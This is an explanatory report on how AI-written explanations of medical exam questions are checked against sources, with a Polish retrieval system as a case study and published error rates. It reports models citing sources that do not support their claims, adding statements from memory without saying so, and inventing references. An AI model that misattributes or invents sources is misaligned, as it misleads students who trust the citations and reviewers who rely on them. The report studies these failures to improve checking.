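# Checking AI-written explanations of medical exam questions against their sources before students see them

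## What is being checked, and what can be wrong with an explanation?

A medical question bank is a collection of practice questions, usually online, that students and doctors use to prepare for an exam. Each question, or item, has a short text (often a patient's history), several answer options and a key, which is the option the examining body has declared correct. After the student picks an option, the software shows an explanation, about a paragraph long, of why the key is right and the other options are wrong. Physicians traditionally write these explanations, but publishers and medical schools now also use large language models to write them, usually from textbook and guideline passages that the explanation links to. The models make mistakes, so their explanations need checking before students read them.

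*Question banks* (Fisher, Leahy and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of Americans preparing for the first part of the US medical licensing examination. They had done 2,666 practice questions on average and spent about half their study time on them. UWorld, a commercial question bank, says it reaches over 90% of US medical students.

### What students do with an explanation

Medical students read the explanations and mostly believe them. In interviews with 15 first-year students, reported in *First-year medical students' use of practice questions to understand science courses* (Al Nafisah, 2026), students cared more about the explanation than the answer, and many read it even when they had answered correctly. About half never went back to a question once the explanation made sense to them, so they would not look again at a mistake in it. Fisher and colleagues interviewed ten second-year students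 and found no scepticism about whether question-bank content was true. Few knew who had written it, and one trusted the questions because the website looked polished.

Studies disagree about how much students learn from explanations. Ryan, Judd and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond right or wrong*, gave 64 medical students three kinds of feedback and then tested them on new, related questions. The students averaged 51.3% after seeing only which option was correct, 56.3% after short explanations of every option, and 59.4% after a longer account of the underlying concept (the gap between the last two could be chance). Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that in most studies, adding an explanation to the correct answer had no further benefit. Part of the disagreement may be because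 the 2020 study tested students on new questions, where an explanation is more useful than when the same fact is tested again.

In the experiment, the median student spent 25 seconds on the option-by-option explanations and 52 seconds on the conceptual ones. That is too little time to verify a textbook reference, so someone has to catch any errors before students see the explanations.

### Why publishers turn to language models

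The reason is mostly money and time. Kaczmarek, Pokrywka and colleagues built a system for Poland's specialist examinations. They note in *Optimizing Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Medical Content for Spaced Repetition Learning* (2025) that paying experts to write explanations is often profitable only for the most popular exams. Medical schools have a similar problem with their own questions. Ch'en, Day and colleagues surveyed eight course directors at one US school for *GPT-4 generated answer rationales to multiple choice assessment questions* (2025). Three had no explanations for any of their practice questions, and the group ranked time as the biggest obstacle. Of the four who estimated how long one explanation takes to write, two said half an hour or more. When GPT-4 wrote the drafts, in August 2023, six of the eight needed four minutes or less to review the set of explanations for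 one question.

When a model does the writing, most of the remaining labour is checking. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (2025), using GPT-4o to write whole exam questions cut the total time from 96 person-hours to 24.5. Writing time fell from 71 hours to 2, but review time fell only from 17 hours to 15. *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education* (2026) found the same pattern on a small scale. A model wrote feedback on 20 students' quizzes in about 11 minutes, and the teachers then spent 56 minutes reviewing and amending it. To save more time than this, a publisher has to reduce the time spent on review.

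### How the text gets its links

The usual way to tie an explanation to sources is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system first searches a document collection, and the model then writes from what the search returns.

1. **Search.** A search program looks through the collection for passages (pieces of documents, often single paragraphs) that bear on the item. Exam items make poor search queries, because one item can touch several topics, so some systems have a language model turn the item into a shorter query first.
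2. **Selection.** A second program ranks the candidates by relevance and keeps the best few. The Polish system keeps ten.
3. **Writing with links.** The language model receives the item, the options, the key and the selected passages, with an instruction to justify the key and to link each claim to the passage it came from.

Each step can go wrong separately. The search can miss the one passage that matters, the selection can keep an irrelevant one, and the model can misreport a good one. The model can also write from medical knowledge it learned in training instead of from the passages, and the resulting sentence looks the same as one drawn from a textbook.

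The third step supplies the answer key because strong models answer most exam items correctly, but not all. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) tested models from the GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 families on Spain's January 2026 specialty-entrance examinations, and the best configuration matched the official key on 795 of 839 items. On the other 44, a model choosing its own answer would have explained why a different option was right. Giving the model the key prevents this, but the model will then defend the key even if it is wrong.

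### Written in advance or answered live

The Polish explanations are written once and stored, so a publisher who works this way can run any number of checks over several weeks and hold back whatever fails. *GenAI and Faculty Collaboration* (McLin, Croniger and Wilson-Delfosse, 2025) describes a medical school that also generated its material first and checked it afterwards. GPT-4o wrote anatomy questions whose explanations each cited at least two open-access sources, and three experts then reviewed them.

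No human can review an AI-written explanation before the student reads it if the explanation is generated on demand. UWorld has put an AI assistant inside its question bank to answer questions that come up during review. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE* reported in August 2025 that OpenEvidence had launched a free model that explains licensing-exam answers to medical students. The only checks possible for such answers are an automatic one, which might run in the seconds available, and the company's inspection of samples afterwards. AMBOSS's assistant draws on articles that clinicians have written and reviewed, and links to them, but that review does not cover the answers the assistant writes. AMBOSS warns users in its *AI Mode Learning FAQs* that AI can make mistakes and that they must verify everything.

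### One item, six faults

The following example is invented, sources included, and the medicine in it is simplified.

> *Item.* A 58-year-old man has had crushing chest pain for one hour. His ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, does not show ST elevation, a pattern typical of a completely blocked coronary artery. His first blood test for troponin is normal. What should the doctor do next?
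>
> A. Send him home.
> B. Repeat the troponin test.
> C. Give a clot-dissolving drug.
>
> *Key.* B
>
> *Explanation.* Injured heart muscle releases the protein troponin, and the level stays high for days after a heart attack (link to a cardiology textbook). The level can still be normal in the first hours, so hospitals take a second sample one to three hours after the first (link to a chest-pain guideline). One normal value therefore does not rule out a heart attack in this man, and he needs the second test before anyone sends him home. Clot-dissolving drugs are for heart attacks with ST elevation, which his ECG does not show.

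As it stands, the explanation is sound. Small changes spoil it in quite different ways.

Suppose the first sentence ended "and after a heart attack the level is back to normal within a day". That is a **false statement**. The first half would still be true, so checkers split explanations into statements, the smallest parts that can be true or false by themselves. If the model made the claim up, and neither the sources nor medical knowledge support it, it is a hallucination. If the model copied it from a bad textbook, it is still false but not a hallucination. The student can't tell either kind of false statement from the true sentences around it, because the model writes them all in the same confident tone. A false statement in that tone is a confident error. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a conceptual paper on AI-written health information, Peng and Feng (2026) argue that readers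 can mistake coherence, specificity and a confident tone for good evidence.

If the wording stays the same but the second link opens a passage about how soon a patient with chest pain should have an ECG, nothing in the explanation becomes false, but it now contains a **true statement whose source does not support it**. Citation support means that the cited passage says what the statement says. It is independent of truth, since the bad textbook above would fully support the false claim about troponin. Peng and Feng separate three questions about any link: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose.

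A source can support a statement and still be out of date. Suppose an explanation tells students to wait six to twelve hours before taking the second troponin sample, and links to a textbook from 2000 that gives exactly this advice. That advice suited the less sensitive troponin tests of the time. A checker that compares only the sentence with the passage will approve this **supported statement whose source is outdated**.

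The third sentence of the explanation differs from the earlier ones because it applies general knowledge to one patient. Suppose it read, "His first value is normal, so he is having a heart attack too early for the test to show it." This would be a **conclusion that does not follow**, because the general statements before it, though true and well supported, show only that a heart attack is possible. Kaczmarek and colleagues had reviewers rate such conclusions separately from textbook facts, though they admit that the line between the two was not always clear.

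Without its last sentence, the explanation would still contain only true, supported and current statements, but a student who chose C would not find out why it was wrong. A **missing point** can do more harm than that. In the pharmacology trial, teachers had to amend 8 of the 20 AI-written feedback files, 4 of them for major faults. The typical major fault was leaving out a critical side effect or a reason not to give the drug.

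Last, the examining body may have published a **wrong key**, giving A as the answer by mistake or because the item is old. A model told to justify A would then explain, fluently and perhaps with a link, that a normal troponin value makes it safe to send the man home, and better writing would only make this error more convincing.

### How to measure a check

Two numbers describe how well a check works. Take 100 statements, 10 of them wrong. If the check flags 8 of the 10, its sensitivity, the share of wrong statements that it flags, is 80%. If it lets through 81 of the 90 correct ones, its specificity, the share of correct statements that it lets through, is 90%. Whoever reads the results gets 17 flags, 9 of them false alarms, and 2 wrong statements go out to students. False alarms weigh more heavily as the writing improves. With 10 wrong statements in 1,000, the same check raises 107 flags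 and only 8 of them are real, and a reviewer who has dismissed a few dozen false alarms may well start to dismiss the real ones too. (Kaczmarek and colleagues use both words in another sense, for ratings from 1 to 4 of how well the model picks out the real difficulties of a question.)

Both figures presuppose that someone knows which statements are wrong. Usually that someone is a panel of human reviewers, so it matters how often independent reviewers give the same verdict. Suppose two of them read 100 explanations. Both pass 84, both reject 4, and they split on the other 12. Their agreement is 88%, which sounds reassuring. But each of them passes 90 explanations out of 100, and two people who did that at random would agree 82% of the time. Measures such as Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved:

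$$\frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33$$

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The low figure fits the reviewers' decisions, since they agreed on only 4 of the 16 explanations that at least one of them rejected. High agreement would not prove the reviewers right, because two reviewers who learned from the same old textbook may share its mistakes.

### Which check for which fault

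No single check covers all six faults. Checks that go statement by statement test only what is on the page, so they cannot detect omissions. Finding a wrong key requires questioning the item itself. One inexpensive way to do this is to have a strong model answer without seeing the key and to send every disagreement to a specialist. Ch'en and colleagues suggest something similar when they remark that GPT-4's wrong answers might point to questions with more than one defensible option. A disagreement does not show whether the model or the key is wrong, and a model that has learned the same outdated medicine as the examiners will agree with the outdated key.

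| Fault | Check meant to catch it | Why it can slip past other checks |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Automatic fact-checking against a wide body of medical literature; expert review | The cited passage may contain the same error |
| True statement, source does not support it | Comparison of each statement with the passage it links to | A reviewer who knows the statement is true has little reason to open the link |
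| Supported statement, outdated source | Dating the sources and removing superseded ones | Statement and passage match |
| Conclusion that does not follow | Human review of the explanation against the item | Each general statement passes by itself |
| Missing point | Human review against the full list of options and the points a student needs | There is no statement to test |
| Wrong key | Specialist review of the item, prompted by its age or by a model's disagreement | The model wrote the explanation to fit the key |

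## How does one working system write and check its explanations?

Kaczmarek and colleagues built their system for Poland's State Specialization Examination (PES, from its Polish initials). Doctors and dentists take it to become specialists, usually after four to six years of residency. The written part has 120 questions with five options each, and candidates need 60% to pass.

The system combines two existing products, Medico PZWL, an online medical library for doctors that supplies the sources, and SuperMemo, a learning app that shows students the items and explanations. The publisher PWN owns Medico. PWN counts SuperMemo World, which makes the app, as part of its group in an undated press release, *Sztuczna inteligencja nie wyręczy lekarza, ale pomoże w pracy* ("Artificial intelligence will not do the doctor's job, but it will help"). Four of the five authors give PWN or SuperMemo World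 as an affiliation, so the makers were rating their own product.

### Collecting the exam questions

The 2023 and 2024 exams were on the examining body's website. The 2021 and 2022 exams came from the Supreme Medical Chamber, the doctors' professional body, which obtained them after years of effort and a lawsuit against the examiners, according to Naczelna Izba Lekarska's *Kolejne pytania z PES udostępnione*. These older exams were page images without searchable text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, converted them into structured text, including the answer keys.

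Kaczmarek and colleagues do not say whether anyone checked this conversion. A single misread letter in the list of answers would give the system a wrong answer to justify. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) excluded two editions of a pharmacists' exam because text recognition had introduced errors. Three members of that team also co-wrote the PES paper.

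The PES team then removed items with pictures and items marked as inconsistent with modern medicine, which left 17,843 items from 149 exams in 46 specialties. If every exam had the full 120 questions, the two filters removed only 37 of 17,880 items, which seems very few. In the study by Lasik and colleagues, medical experts rejected the question itself in 167 of 1,200 ratings, sometimes because it was outdated. However, the researchers had removed the answer options, which may have made some questions unclear.

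### Finding ten passages

Medico held more than 120,000 documents, including textbooks, journal articles and guidelines, all in Polish and none written for patients. Its search engine matches keywords and thousands of medical synonyms. Doctors normally type one word or a short question into it.

The full text of an exam item can mislead a keyword search. One item from the autumn 2024 internal medicine exam asks what frailty syndrome means, and its five options mention disability, osteoporosis and bleeding under the skin. A search on all of that text could return many passages about osteoporosis. The system therefore gives the question, the options and the answer key to a language model, which writes a short query. Including the key helps focus the search but may also make it one-sided. A query written around the right answer will probably find passages that support it more easily than passages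 that explain why the other four are wrong.

In everyday use Medico has to answer within a second, so its reranker, the program that sorts search results by relevance, reads only a snippet of about 140 characters from each document. The exam explanations had no time limit, so the team used a more powerful reranker, gave it up to 200 candidates per item, and had it read whole paragraphs of about 500 words.

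The ten best passages go to GPT-4o, which has to explain why the keyed answer is correct. To choose that number, the team withheld the key, told the model to rely only on the passages, and tested how well it answered the exam questions. It did much worse with fewer than ten passages and hardly any better with more. This test shows how many passages the model needs to pick the right option, but it may need a different number to write a good explanation.

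Students see the explanation in SuperMemo after they answer, with links that open the source paragraphs. The app shows each item again when it estimates that the student's chance of remembering it has dropped to a set level, typically 90%. The explanation comes back with the item, so a student may read any mistake in it several times.

### True statements and properly sourced ones

Reviewers scored each explanation on seven qualities, from 1 (complete failure) to 4 (no significant shortcomings), with no neutral score. They also counted how many of the ten passages were relevant, meaning that the passage contained at least some of the information needed to answer the question.

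Two of the seven scores matter most for finding errors. *Accuracy* measures whether the statements are true. A reviewer accepted a statement after finding support for it in any of the ten passages or, failing that, in the wider medical literature. *Credibility* measures whether the explanation gives the right source for each statement. It had to cite every passage that supported the statement and none that were irrelevant or contradictory. If no passage helped, the model could use what it had learned in training, but the explanation had to disclose this.

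The chest-pain example from the previous section shows how the two can differ. It includes the true statement that troponin can still be normal in the first hours after a heart attack.

- If the link opens a passage about ECGs, accuracy stays high and credibility drops.
- If the statement has no link because the model wrote it from memory without saying so, the same thing happens.
- If three of the ten passages support the statement and the explanation links to only one, credibility drops again, though the student has lost nothing.
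- If the explanation instead makes the false claim that troponin is back to normal within a day, and a bad textbook among the ten passages agrees, a reviewer following the rules could give full marks for both.

The third case makes the results hard to interpret. The credibility score counts both a serious fault, a link that does not support the statement, and a trivial one, a missing extra reference. Readers therefore cannot tell from a low score how often a student who clicks a link will find a source that does not support the statement.

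Both scores also apply to the explanation as a whole, so an explanation with nine correct statements and one wrong dose might well get a 3 for accuracy, since a 3 means mostly good.

### What the reviewers found

During development, five medical students in their clinical years rated each of three versions of the system on its explanations for 200 items, 40 apiece from internal medicine, paediatrics, family medicine, psychiatry and general surgery. When the team was satisfied with the results, it ran a validation on 219 new explanations from 22 specialties, ten from each except emergency medicine, which had nine because one item contained an image. Six final-year students from a different university joined them for the validation, and one student from each group rated each explanation.

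| Average score | Original search | With query rewriting | With better reranking as well | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages (of 10) | 4.59 | 5.44 | 6.83 | 6.11 |
| Accuracy (1–4) | 3.46 | 3.45 | 3.56 | 3.57 |
| Credibility (1–4) | 2.91 | 2.73 | 3.23 | 2.92 |
| Logic (1–4) | 3.67 | 3.70 | 3.86 | 3.68 |
| Completeness (1–4) | 3.59 | 3.73 | 3.87 | 3.64 |
| Conciseness (1–4) | 3.44 | 3.43 | 3.69 | 3.63 |
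| Readability (1–4) | 3.78 | 3.80 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
| Preferring the better source when sources conflict (1–4) | 3.50 | 2.60 | 3.43 | 3.78 |

The search clearly improved, but the effect on accuracy is much less certain. A gain of 0.10 on 200 items could be due to chance, at least if the two rounds of ratings are treated as independent, and the authors report no significance test. More encouragingly, the standard deviation of accuracy scores fell from 0.90 to 0.62, which suggests that the better search mainly reduced the number of really bad explanations.

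Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that relevant passages matter more than anything else. They also write that changes which found more of them improved all the other scores, but their own figures contradict this. Query rewriting added almost one relevant passage per item, yet credibility fell, accuracy did not change, and the model got worse at choosing between conflicting sources. Most of the scores rose together only with the better reranker.

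How many explanations had serious problems? The authors give averages and standard deviations but not the number of 1s and 2s. Some of it can be worked out. If every accuracy score in the validation had been between 3 and 4, with the average at 3.57, the standard deviation could not have been higher than

$$\sqrt{(4 - 3.57)(3.57 - 3)} \approx 0.50$$

The actual standard deviation for accuracy is 0.66, so some explanations must have scored below 3. If every final score was either 2 or less or 3 or more, as the procedure for settling disputes seems designed to ensure, then between about 3% and 15% of the 219 explanations scored 2 or less for accuracy, meaning that reviewers judged them mostly negatively. For credibility, with an average of 2.92 and a standard deviation of 0.72, the same calculation gives 10% to 38%. These ranges are wide, but they are more informative than the average accuracy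 score of 3.57 out of 4, which sounds very good.

The team used expert-written explanations from existing Polish courses as its gold standard when it designed the scoring scheme, but it does not report having reviewers score any of them, so there is also no human baseline for the marks. Human authors make mistakes too, and their explanations might have scored higher or lower than 3.57.

### When two reviewers disagreed

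In the validation, the two reviewers gave identical accuracy scores to 57% of the explanations. For another 32%, their scores differed but were both low (1 and 2) or both high (3 and 4). The team called this partial agreement and did nothing further about it. It counted only the remaining 11%, about 24 explanations, as disputes. For credibility, the reviewers agreed fully on 38% of the explanations and partially on 28%, leaving about a third in dispute.

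A third annotator settled the disputes. This person had not seen the explanation before, knew that the first two had disagreed, and judged only the scores in conflict. Kaczmarek and colleagues do not give the third annotator's qualifications.

This procedure is reasonable for calculating an average, but it's a poor way to find mistakes. Suppose one reviewer notices a wrong dose and gives a 3, while the other misses it and gives a 4. The rules count these scores as agreement, so nobody checks the explanation again. Accuracy scores differed in this way for about 70 explanations, and in each case one reviewer may have seen something the other missed. A publisher who wanted to correct errors would follow up on all of them.

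The reviewers would also have agreed often by chance, because most scores were 3s and 4s. If each reviewer gave a high score to nine explanations in ten, the observed 89% agreement would correspond to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.4. The paper does not report kappa. The highest agreement it reports, 90% for choosing between conflicting sources, comes mostly from cases where both reviewers found no conflict and left the score blank.

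Reviewers can agree much more closely than this when the task is narrower. Lasik and colleagues asked six medical experts for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a short answer was correct, with the official answer beside it. They included 15 control items in each expert's set and used them to exclude one expert whose verdicts were outliers. The other five reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.92 on these items. Judging an entire explanation on a four-point scale is harder, and Kaczmarek and colleagues admit that their guidelines for rating credibility need to be more precise.

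### Did the model fall back on its own knowledge?

Between the end of development and the validation, credibility dropped from 3.23 to 2.92 and the number of relevant passages fell, while accuracy stayed the same. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that Medico had less material on narrow specialties, and that GPT-4o filled the gaps with what it had learned in training. The statements would then still be true, but their links would be wrong or missing.

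This is plausible and fits the reviewers' impressions. They noticed more faulty attribution in the validation but no more factual errors. During development, they had already seen explanations become vague when most of the passages were irrelevant, and GPT-4o had seemed to cite a random source rather than none.

The drop may also have come from a change in reviewers. Half of the validation ratings came from a new group of students, and reviewers agreed least on credibility. The paper describes the other scores as steady, but logic, completeness and readability all fell by about 0.2. A shortage of sources might explain the lower logic and completeness scores. It is a less obvious reason for worse readability, which is mostly about grammar and clarity, so the new students may simply have been stricter. In that case, only part of the fall in credibility is due to the sources. The paper does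 not give scores for each specialty, which would help separate the two explanations because a shortage of sources should lower scores in narrow fields but not in internal medicine.

The steady accuracy score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because errors are hardest to spot when no passage covers the topic. A student can check a statement against a relevant passage by comparing the two texts, but without one has to search the medical literature, on a question written for doctors with years of training in that specialty. The score could therefore have stayed steady because the model's own knowledge was good, or because the reviewers missed more of its mistakes.

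A model's own knowledge of this material is probably worse than its exam scores suggest. Lasik and colleagues rewrote Polish exam questions so that models could rely less on the answer options. Some questions had no options, and others required the model to recognise that none of the options was right. The best of the 21 models they tested, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 31 percentage points lower on the Polish exams in this harder format. GPT-4o is a different model, but the result is a reason for caution about any system that relies on a model to fill gaps from memory because the model does well on multiple-choice exams.

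A publisher could act on this without knowing which explanation is right. Because the system finds its passages before it writes, it could set aside items for which the search found little relevant material and send those to a specialist first. It would need an automatic estimate of relevance, since in this study people counted the relevant passages.

### Who did the checking, and how much of it

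The reviewers Kaczmarek and colleagues describe were eleven medical students, although their conclusion says the output went through "rigorous manual verification by medical specialists". Physicians advised on what makes a good explanation, and a medical expert helped write the instructions for GPT-4o, but the authors name no specialist who rated the explanations. Descriptions of this project seem to use "specialist" loosely. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that doctors, paramedics and medical students produced the training data for Medico's everyday reranker, while *MedicoPZWL*, Adam Mickiewicz University's page about its work on the search engine, credits "qualified specialists" with annotating the texts.

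A final-year student can tell whether an explanation reports a source paragraph accurately, and that was a large part of the reviewers' job. But the explanations are for residents close to the end of their specialist training, who know far more about their field than the students do. A student is unlikely to notice, for example, that an explanation describes a treatment that specialists gave up two years ago, particularly if one of the ten passages still recommends it.

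It is also unclear how many of the explanations anyone read. The authors describe validating 219 of 17,843 items, or 1.2%, and adding the 200 items from development brings the total to 2.3%. Yet they state that the "final validated comments" went into SuperMemo, which sounds as if someone had approved each one. Reviewers may have read the rest, but the authors don't describe such a step or mention correcting or withholding the explanations that scored badly. They measured quality on a sample, and how far a publisher can rely on that sample to judge the remaining explanations depends on how many errors the publisher is willing to accept.

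Reading all 17,843 items would have been a big but feasible job. Six of the eight American course directors needed at most four minutes per item. At four minutes each, the reading would take one person about 1,200 hours, or 30 weeks of full-time work. Checking every link would take longer, and specialists from 46 fields would have to divide the work.

### What has happened to the product

It is unclear whether students are using these explanations yet. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe the courses as already available in SuperMemo, with about 18,000 items in 22 specialties, which seems inconsistent with the 17,843 items in 46 specialties that they say they collected. However, they write in their conclusion that the system is still in the final stages of development and will "soon" go live. In a post announcing the paper, SuperMemo gave the total as nearly 20,000 questions in February 2025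 and expected the courses to be in use from March.

Medico itself is in use. The Medical University of Lublin's *Free access to AI platform for students and teaching staff* announces a free three-month trial from 28 April 2025, with SuperMemo flashcards and a chatbot called MediChat, but does not mention the exam explanations. PWN's press release, *Sztuczna inteligencja nie wyręczy lekarza, ale pomoże w pracy*, lists a bank of PES questions among Medico's features but does not specify whether the questions come with AI-written explanations. Medico PZWL's undated information sheet for universities, *Wykorzystaj moc AI i medycyny opartej na dowodach naukowych*, does not list the question bank as a feature. None of these documents gives an error rate for explanations in use or describes a way for students to report mistakes.

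Medico's public assurances are about the platform in general. According to the information sheet, a programme council oversees the accuracy of the content, and PWN's press release says the council has more than 20 experts. Neither document says that the council reads AI-written text. PWN also states that all its AI's answers are based only on verified content. It presents no test of this claim, and the PES study gives a reason to want one. That study suggests that GPT-4o may have added statements from memory when the ten passages it was given for each item fell short.

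## How often are explanations wrong before anyone checks them, and does retrieval help?

In published tests, the share of AI-written medical explanations and answers with at least one mistake ranges from about 1% to more than half. The share depends on the model, the kind of question and, to a surprising degree, who counts the mistakes. Retrieval helps less than its popularity suggests, and in the most thorough test so far it made the answers slightly worse.

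### Explanations written without a supplied library

The simplest way to get an explanation is to paste the question into a chatbot. Ch’en and colleagues did this in August 2023 with GPT-4 and 80 text-only questions about patients, asking it to choose an answer and explain every option. GPT-4 chose correctly on 75 questions. For the other five, they gave it the correct answers and had it write the explanations again. Eight course directors then each rated ten sets of explanations for questions they had written themselves.

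The course directors rated 62 of the 80 sets very accurate, 16 somewhat accurate and 2 somewhat inaccurate. They would have used 53 as written, 16 after minor changes and 9 after major ones, and they rejected 2. About a third therefore needed some work, but this is not an error rate, because a course director may also rewrite a correct explanation that is too long or pitched at the wrong level. It is also unclear whether a "somewhat accurate" set contained a false statement, so the share of sets with errors could be anywhere from 2.5% to 22.5%. Only one person read each set, so we don't know whether a second reader would have agreed.

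Tong (2024), in *Can ChatGPT generate practice question explanations for medical students*, reports a more direct count from another US school. ChatGPT answered 94 faculty-written questions, and the study compared its explanations with the faculty's. ChatGPT chose the right option at the first attempt on three-quarters of the questions, and 2.7% of its explanations for those were inaccurate, compared with 34.6% when it chose wrongly and was then given the correct answer. Overall, roughly one in ten explanations was inaccurate, and most of these were for questions ChatGPT had first answered wrongly.

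If a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, giving it the answer key, as the Polish system does, does not supply that knowledge. Ch'en and colleagues also saw lower ratings for the questions GPT-4 had first answered wrongly, though some of those questions may have been ambiguous.

The error rate also varies with the type of question. Kondo, Okamoto and Kondo (2025), in *Pilot Study on Using Large Language Models for Educational Resource Development*, had Microsoft's Copilot explain 100 exam questions in February and March 2024. The questions came from Japan's national exam for radiological technologists, who operate X-ray machines and scanners. Two qualified instructors found errors in 8 of 72 explanations for text questions (11%), 2 of 9 for calculations (22%) and 10 of 19 for questions with images (53%).

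One of the calculations shows why a correct answer is no guarantee of a correct explanation. The question asks how blurred the edge of a blood vessel will look on an X-ray. The X-rays come from a spot 0.3 mm wide, the detector is 100 cm away from it, and the vessel lies 20 cm in front of the detector. To get the blur, one multiplies the width of the spot by the distance from vessel to detector and divides by the distance from spot to vessel:

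$$0.3 \text{ mm} \times \frac{20}{80} = 0.075 \text{ mm} = 75\ \mu\text{m}$$

Copilot divided by 100 instead of 80 and got 60 μm. It then chose 75 as the closest option, although 50 was also listed and is closer to 60. The two mistakes cancelled out, so Copilot chose the right option, but its formula will mislead any student who reuses it. When Kondo and colleagues repeated the prompt ten times, the formula changed from one attempt to the next.

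Language models have become much better at arithmetic since early 2024, but they still misread images. In *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), a language model graded the reasoning of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, step by step. When GPT-5 reached the right answer, 592 of its 3,903 steps (15%) were still wrong, and 63% of those errors involved a misread image. The steps that the answer depended on were right 96% of the time, but a student reading the explanation would also see the steps that the answer didn't need.

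### The same questions with and without retrieval

Copilot could search the web, but it was not also tested without search, so its error rate does not show whether searching helped. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on a large scale in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They took 100 questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service and 100 in the style of the US licensing exam. Two models from 2024 answered every question once with retrieval and once without, giving 800 answers. The models were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta that anyone can download.

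The search returned 16 passages per question from PubMed (a database of biomedical articles), clinical guidelines, 18 textbooks, the medical reference StatPearls, and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgments covering each stage of the process.

Experts judged only 22% of the retrieved passages relevant, meaning that they supported, at least partly, one or more of the question's must-have statements (the facts a good answer has to contain). The share was only 15% for exam-style questions, whose long patient histories seem to make the search less accurate. For 37% of those questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages was relevant. The Polish system did much better, with about six in ten passages relevant, but it used a curated library and a stronger reranker, and its passages were judged by a looser definition of relevance.

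GPT-4o gave an average of 4.9 references per answer, of which 1.8 were relevant passages, 2.6 were irrelevant ones and the rest came from the model's memory. It did not use about half of the relevant passages it received. A reference counted as irrelevant can still be appropriate, because it may support a minor sentence in the answer but no must-have statement. Llama produced more than a third of its references from memory, and the researchers could not find 77% of those anywhere.

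**Were the answers better?** They were not, on any of the measures.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without any false statement | 68% → 62% | 39.5% → 38.5% |
| Share of statements that are true | down 1.6 points | down 1.9 points |
| Share of must-have statements covered | down 0.4 points | down 5.4 points |
| Correct option chosen (full set of exam-style questions) | 71.1% → 70.5% | 49.4% → 45.8% |

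The fall from 68% to 62% is a net loss of 12 answers in 200. That could be chance if retrieval changed the verdict on more than about 37 answers, in either direction, but Kim and colleagues do not report how many changed. Still, all the measures moved the same way for both models, so it is hard to argue that retrieval helped.

The 68% figure is uncertain because two experts who judged the truth of the same statements reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.51. A different panel might have found noticeably more or fewer errors. The comparison between answers is more reliable, because the same expert judged all four answers to a given question.

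One question gave a blood level of 28 ng/mL for the hormone prolactin. GPT-4o correctly called this normal when it answered from memory. With retrieval, it called the same level abnormal, apparently because a passage put the upper limit at 25, which did not fit the case in question. Comparing the new sentence with that passage would not reveal the error, because the two agreed.

Similarly, when a patient asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time, GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg, probably because several of the studies it had received used 400 mg as their standard dose. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models discussed how long the patient would be ill. When retrieval supplied passages about past epidemics, they discussed the length of the flu season instead.

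### Why 95% correct is not enough

GPT-4o had a 32% error rate without retrieval, but its individual statements were wrong much less often. With retrieval, between 95% and 97% of the statements that carried a reference were true, whether the reference was relevant, irrelevant or from memory. The error rate is higher because the answers were long and a single false statement makes the whole answer count as wrong. The experts judged 15,970 statements in 800 answers, or about 20 per answer.

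Suppose every statement has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are true is then

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

and 64% of the answers would contain an error. The same calculation for other lengths and accuracies gives these shares of explanations with at least one false statement:

| Statements that are true | 5 statements | 10 statements | 20 statements |
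|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 98% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 99.5% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The real figures are not quite as bad as this, because errors cluster. When a model misinterprets a question, as with the flu season, it gets several statements wrong in that answer, while other answers are unaffected. If about 96% of GPT-4o's statements were true and errors were independent, 44% of its answers would have no error. The experts found that 62% had none. With 96% of statements true, the answers with errors would have averaged about two each.

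Explanations for exam items are often shorter than the answers in this study. The chest-pain example from the first section makes perhaps seven or eight statements. Still, if each explanation makes ten statements, a publisher who wants no more than one explanation in twenty to contain an error needs roughly 99.5% of the statements to be true, or slightly less if errors cluster in the same explanations. Longer explanations are more likely to contain an error, which is a problem because the longer conceptual ones may be better for learning.

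### Two ways to improve the search

Kim and colleagues tried two repairs. The first was filtering, in which a separate program removes irrelevant passages before the model starts to write. GPT-4o, without special training, kept only 32% of the relevant passages. Llama-3.1-8B kept 66% after the team trained it on 3,200 passages labelled by the experts, and 59% of what it kept was relevant. So a publisher who wants a decent filter probably has to pay experts to label some passages first.

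The second was **query reformulation**. The model drafts an answer from memory, and the system searches with that draft instead of the question. An exam question describes a patient without naming the disease, but a draft answer names the disease, the test and the drug, which are the words textbooks use. Searching with drafts raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32%, as measured by the trained filter. A wrong draft can bring back passages about the wrong disease, but a system that already has the answer key can largely avoid this.

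The team tested both repairs together on five collections of multiple-choice questions. Compared with no retrieval, Llama gained up to 12 percentage points on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA, two of the harder collections. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two, but nothing on the other three, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval. These gains are somewhat inflated because each is the best result from six settings for the number of passages.

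These gains are also in choosing the right option, which a publisher with the answer key does not need help with. Nobody rated explanations from the repaired system, so it is unknown whether they contained fewer false statements. The Polish results suggest some caution, because query rewriting found more relevant passages there too, but accuracy did not change.

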